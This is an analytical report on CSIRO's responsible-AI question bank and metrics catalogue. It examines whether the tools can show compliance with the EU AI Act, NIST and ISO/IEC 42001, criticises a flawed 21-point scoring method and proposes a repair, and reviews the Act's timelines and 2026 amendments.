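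This feedback is good evidence that the framework suits the investors who helped to design it. The figures on its release are evidence only of interest. On the first day 23 media outlets covered it, and in the first week more than 1,000 people downloaded the report and about 100 downloaded the toolkit. (The question bank paper mistakenly dates the release to April 2023; CSIRO (2024) announced it on 29 April 2024.) None of this shows whether a company with a high score handles AI better than one with a low score. Lee and her co-authors planned to survey the people who had downloaded the framework. They also planned separate user testing for the catalogue's eleven metrics, which the team described in 2023 as already under way.

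Alphinity's *One Year On* (2025) describes the framework in use, though Alphinity is one of its makers. The firm had used it in 15 more meetings with companies. The health insurer Medibank had adopted it as a benchmark for its own practices, and the online retailer MercadoLibre had also found it helpful. Alphinity most often advised companies, including CaixaBank, Intuitive Surgical and Aristocrat Leisure, to publish a responsible AI policy. Commonwealth Bank had published one in 2023, after similar feedback during the original project. Whether a company has published a policy is easy to verify, but a "yes" reveals little about quality.

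Alphinity describes the disclosure of responsible AI metrics as still in its early stages. It would like companies to report AI-related incidents, energy use, cost savings, the number and results of audits, and the number and types of complaints. The framework had asked for much the same figures a year earlier. In May 2025, few companies published them, so investors couldn't use them to compare companies. The team's reply to the yes/no objection therefore still depended largely on figures that companies had yet to disclose.

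## Can the tools show that an AI system meets the EU AI Act, NIST or ISO requirements?

The tools cannot show that an AI system meets these requirements, although the question bank can help an organisation find out where it falls short. The CSIRO team took questions from all three documents, and for the EU AI Act it also matched legal requirements to questions. But proof requires evidence about a particular system or organisation and someone with the authority to reject that evidence, and a questionnaire that a company fills in about itself provides neither.

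| Document | Source of questions | Requirements matched to questions | What a perfect score would prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, 10 added | Yes, with a scoring method | Nothing in law |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Yes, 22 added | Requirements extracted, but no scoring method | Nothing, since certification needs an outside audit |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Yes, from the first version | No | Nothing, since the framework has no pass mark |

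### A law, a guide and a standard

The EU AI Act is binding law, and its duties depend on a system's risk. The European Commission's web page *AI Act* describes four levels of risk. The Act bans some practices, such as social scoring. It puts strict duties on high-risk systems, lighter transparency duties on some others, and none on the rest. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that the EU already regulates, as in robot-assisted surgery, or because it has a listed use, such as sorting job applications or scoring people for credit.

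The NIST framework's four functions are govern (set policies and responsibilities), map (work out the context and what could go wrong), measure (test and track the risks) and manage (decide what to do about them). The framework is voluntary and organisations can adopt as much of it as they like, so two companies can truthfully say they follow it while doing very different amounts of work.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and reviews an organisation uses to manage its AI work. An outside body can audit and certify the organisation. The certificate covers the organisation, while the Act's high-risk duties apply to particular AI systems, so a certified lender could still sell a credit-scoring model that isn't accurate enough for the Act.

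### From requirements to questions

When Lee and colleagues revised the bank, one researcher extracted 25 requirements from the EU AI Act and 30 from the ISO standard, and three others reviewed the results. After removing overlaps with existing questions, the team added 10 questions from the Act and 22 from the standard. The ISO questions cover topics such as project management, staff competence and leadership. These questions make up more than half of the 40 on AI management, which helps explain why accountability is now the bank's largest heading.

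The bank covers more of the EU AI Act than the ten new questions drawn from it, because it already included many questions from ALTAI, the EU's older self-assessment list. Filtering the bank by source can therefore miss relevant questions. For example, the question on traceability and logging bears directly on the Act's record-keeping duty, but its label names only ALTAI. A company preparing for the Act needs to know which legal duty each question relates to.

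Lee and colleagues write that they validated the bank's conformity with "mainstream regulations and industry standards". They appear to mean the review by three colleagues, since they mention no lawyer, regulator or accredited auditor. Such a review can catch a missed requirement, but it is weaker evidence that a "yes" to the matching question would satisfy a court.

The paper contains no mapping for NIST compliance, though one would be fairly easy to build. The bank's question about roles and lines of communication fits under NIST's "govern" function, the one about the application's intended scope under "map", and the one about regular safety evaluation under "measure". Even a complete mapping would show only which parts of the framework an organisation had addressed.

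The metrics catalogue has a looser connection to these documents. It treats the Act as a legal resource for accountability and NIST's framework as a guideline. The Act's risk levels are also a useful model for setting an organisation's risk tolerance, one of the catalogue's eleven practices. But *Towards a Responsible AI Metrics Catalogue* dates from November 2023 and refers to the "proposed" Act, so it is not a suitable guide to the final text. The paper mentions capAI, a separate procedure for assessing conformity with the draft Act, which was much closer to a compliance tool.

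### The 21-point check

The question bank paper goes furthest with the EU AI Act, for which it sets out a method of scoring a high-risk system:

1. Lee and colleagues identified 21 requirements for high-risk systems, covering matters such as risk management, data, record keeping, human oversight and cybersecurity.
2. They matched each requirement to one or more questions in the bank. One question, for instance, is whether the organisation has set up a system for assessing and treating AI risks on an ongoing basis.
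3. The user answers "yes", "no" or "not applicable". A "yes" earns one point and a "no" earns none. "Not applicable" exempts the question from scoring.
4. The user adds up the points, with every question counting equally, and compares the total, S, with a threshold, T, that the user has chosen.

| Total | Result |
|---|---|
| S = 21 | Full compliance |
| T ≤ S < 21 | Partial compliance |
| S < T | Non-compliant |

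The printed formula mistakenly adds up only questions 1 to 10, although the text describes 21. The 10 may be left over from the paper's list of ten example requirements. If a programmer copied the formula, no system could score above 10, and with a threshold of 15 every system would be non-compliant.

The paper does not list the other eleven requirements or the full set of matched questions, so a company that wants to run the check must reconstruct them. The company must also decide how to handle a requirement with two matching questions, since the method allows this but still counts only 21 points.

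The scoring has a more serious fault: a system with even one "not applicable" answer can never reach the top result, which always requires 21 points. Suppose a company sets T at 15 and assesses a system that gets 19 "yes" answers and two "not applicable". One of those two might be the duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI, which doesn't apply to a system that never talks to anyone. The system scores 19, which is "partial compliance", even though it meets every requirement that applies to it.

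The second system gets 20 "yes" answers and one "no", because the company has no risk management system. It scores 20, which is also "partial compliance". But the Act requires a risk management system for high-risk AI, and doing well on the other 20 requirements doesn't excuse the company from that one.

Changing the threshold can't fix this, because the system with the unmet duty scores higher than the one without. Any threshold low enough to pass the better system also passes the worse one. A company can also choose a threshold that suits it. With T at 10, a system could fail eleven legal requirements and still be rated partly compliant.

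Some requirements also combine several duties. The human oversight requirement includes monitoring the system, guarding against over-reliance on it, and being able to override its output or interrupt it, for example with a stop button. A recruitment firm might answer "yes" because it has a stop button, even though its staff accept every ranking the software gives them.

### How to repair the score

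A simple fix would be to count only the requirements that apply and mark each one pass or fail, though Lee and colleagues do not propose this. The user would then report the share of applicable requirements passed and list every failure. Even one failure means the system has an unmet legal duty, whatever the overall share. If nothing fails, the result is "no gap found", a weaker claim than "full compliance".

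| Answers | Published method, T = 15 | Repaired method |
|---|---|---|
| 19 yes, 2 not applicable | 19, partial compliance | 19 of 19, no gap found |
| 20 yes, 1 no | 20, partial compliance | 20 of 21, risk management duty unmet |
| 10 yes, 11 not applicable | 10, non-compliant | 10 of 10, no gap found, 11 exemptions to check |

The last row shows a new weakness. A company could improve its result by changing each awkward "no" to "not applicable", so every exemption needs a written reason and a review by someone outside the project team. Bundled requirements also need to be split, or the result for the stop button will continue to hide the problem of over-reliance.

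A pass-or-fail result also looks more precise than the law is. Lawyers can disagree about whether a system is accurate enough for its purpose, or whether its human oversight is adequate. But a method that shows which duty is in dispute is better than one in which 20 good answers can hide whether that duty is met.

Even a result that shows no problems is still the company's own opinion, and a company that gives misleading answers to the question bank gets a higher score. By contrast, the European Commission's AI Office can check the systems it supervises by inspecting premises, examining records and asking staff for explanations, under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act. A company that gives the AI Office misleading information can be fined.

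### Eight questions for the supplier of a foundation model

Many companies build AI products on a foundation model that they didn't train and can't fully inspect. Lee and colleagues therefore provide eight questions, drawn mainly from the Act, that the developer of an AI agent can ask about its model supplier. They pair each question with a type of disclosure that could support the answer.

| Does the model's supplier... | Disclosure to request |
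|---|---|
| assess and treat risks on an ongoing basis? | Risk assessment and mitigation report |
| involve external experts in managing risks? | The same report |
| assess the quality of its training data sources? | Summary of training data |
| document its use of copyrighted training data in detail? | Summary of training data |
| provide a technical specification? | The specification |
| provide instructions that users can understand? | User instructions |
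| assess and document environmental impact? | Energy use, carbon emissions, tonnes of waste |
| evaluate the model throughout its life and document the results? | Testing report |

These questions are better than most in the bank because each concerns something the developer can ask to see. But a testing report may not cover the developer's use of the model. A supplier might test thoroughly whether a model gives dangerous medical advice and never test whether it can safely issue refunds. The developer of a refund agent would need to run that test itself, with the agent's own tools and permissions. A small developer may also have no way to make a large supplier answer.

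The amended Act should help with this. When a company supplies a model for use in a high-risk system, it and the system's provider must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of open-source tools and components are exempt, unless they are supplying general-purpose models. A ninth question could therefore be whether the contract gives the developer enough access to test the model for its own purpose.

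### Where the law stands in late 2026

The high-risk duties that the 21-point check covers don't apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them because the technical standards and the national authorities weren't ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

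The duties generally apply to systems already on the market before those dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Two identical recruitment tools could therefore get the same score on the check but have different legal duties, because one first went on sale in 2026 and the other in 2028.

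One of the ten printed requirements, telling people that they are dealing with an AI system or AI-generated content, has a different timetable. The duty also covers systems that are not high-risk, and the Act's transparency rules began to apply in August 2026. Providers of generative systems already on sale by then had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the rule on marking generated content. A company that put off the whole check until 2027 would therefore miss a duty that already applies.

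The Act offers one way to show compliance that is stronger than a questionnaire. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, which is a European standard written to support the law and listed in the EU's Official Journal, the authorities presume that the provider complies with the requirements the standard covers. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and only one harmonised standard is available so far.

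That standard is EN 18286, which covers quality management systems for organisations that provide AI systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard's publication in July. According to the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert, it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission listed it. A company that follows it benefits from the presumption for its quality management system, but not for its training data or human oversight, because the remaining standards are still in development.

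ISO/IEC 42001 certification gives no presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act, because the standard is not on the EU's list of harmonised standards. According to Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the AI Office indicated in May 2024 that the standard wasn't fully aligned with the final Act. Certification may still be useful, since a company that has already assigned responsibilities and documented its risks has less to do to comply with the Act. But good answers to the bank's 22 ISO questions don't earn a company the certificate, which wouldn't establish legal compliance anyway.

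Suppliers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025. The Commission has not yet requested harmonised standards for these suppliers and refers them to a code of practice instead. European Parliament Research notes that the code, unlike a harmonised standard, cannot give a presumption of conformity. The eight supplier questions cannot give one either.

In the United States, NIST's framework still matters as a source of good practice. NIST's draft guide to generative AI, which covers 12 risks, is not one of the question bank's seven sources, so a company that uses the bank to follow NIST's advice on generative AI should compare the bank's questions with the guide.

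Australia's Voluntary AI Safety Standard of 2024 set out ten guardrails, which the government has since replaced with six practices. Lee and colleagues mention the standard but did not draw questions from it. Both the standard and the practices are voluntary, so the law does not require Australian companies to meet either. A company will still have to sort its answers to the question bank under the six practices itself.

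### Questions that need revision

The current bank dates from January 2025, before the EU amended the Act, so companies that use it for compliance need to update several questions themselves. These changes matter most:

| Subject | What changed in 2026 | What to ask now |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | A ban on AI that generates sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material, applies from 2 December 2026 | Could the system produce such material, and what reliably prevents it? |
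| High-risk status | AI used only for convenience or efficiency is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety | What would happen if this component failed? |
| Staff training | Organisations must support AI literacy but need not guarantee any particular level | What has the organisation done for the staff who use this system? |
| Bias testing | More organisations may use sensitive personal data to find and correct bias, under strict conditions | Is the data strictly necessary, and does its use meet every condition? |
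| Technical documents | Small and some mid-sized companies may use a simplified form | Does the company qualify, and has it used the official form? |
| Cybersecurity | Meeting the EU's separate cybersecurity rules for digital products can satisfy this part of the Act | Do those rules cover the system, and does it meet them? |

The change on bias affects two of the bank's principles. Its fairness questions include some about racial and gender bias, which a team may be unable to detect without data on race or gender. Its privacy questions include some meant to limit the collection of such data. The European Union now allows providers and deployers of a wider range of systems to use sensitive data to detect bias, but only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access, keep the data from other parties, delete it afterwards and record why they needed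 it. A team that answered the fairness and privacy questions separately could easily miss how they affect each other.

The check also needs a question before its current 21 on whether the Act bans the system outright, because a score against the high-risk requirements is irrelevant for a banned system. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product-safety law gives equal protection and can replace some of those requirements, so the right number of questions may soon differ between a medical device and a recruitment tool. Each matched question should therefore list the article of the Act it corresponds to and the date when somebody last checked it against the law.
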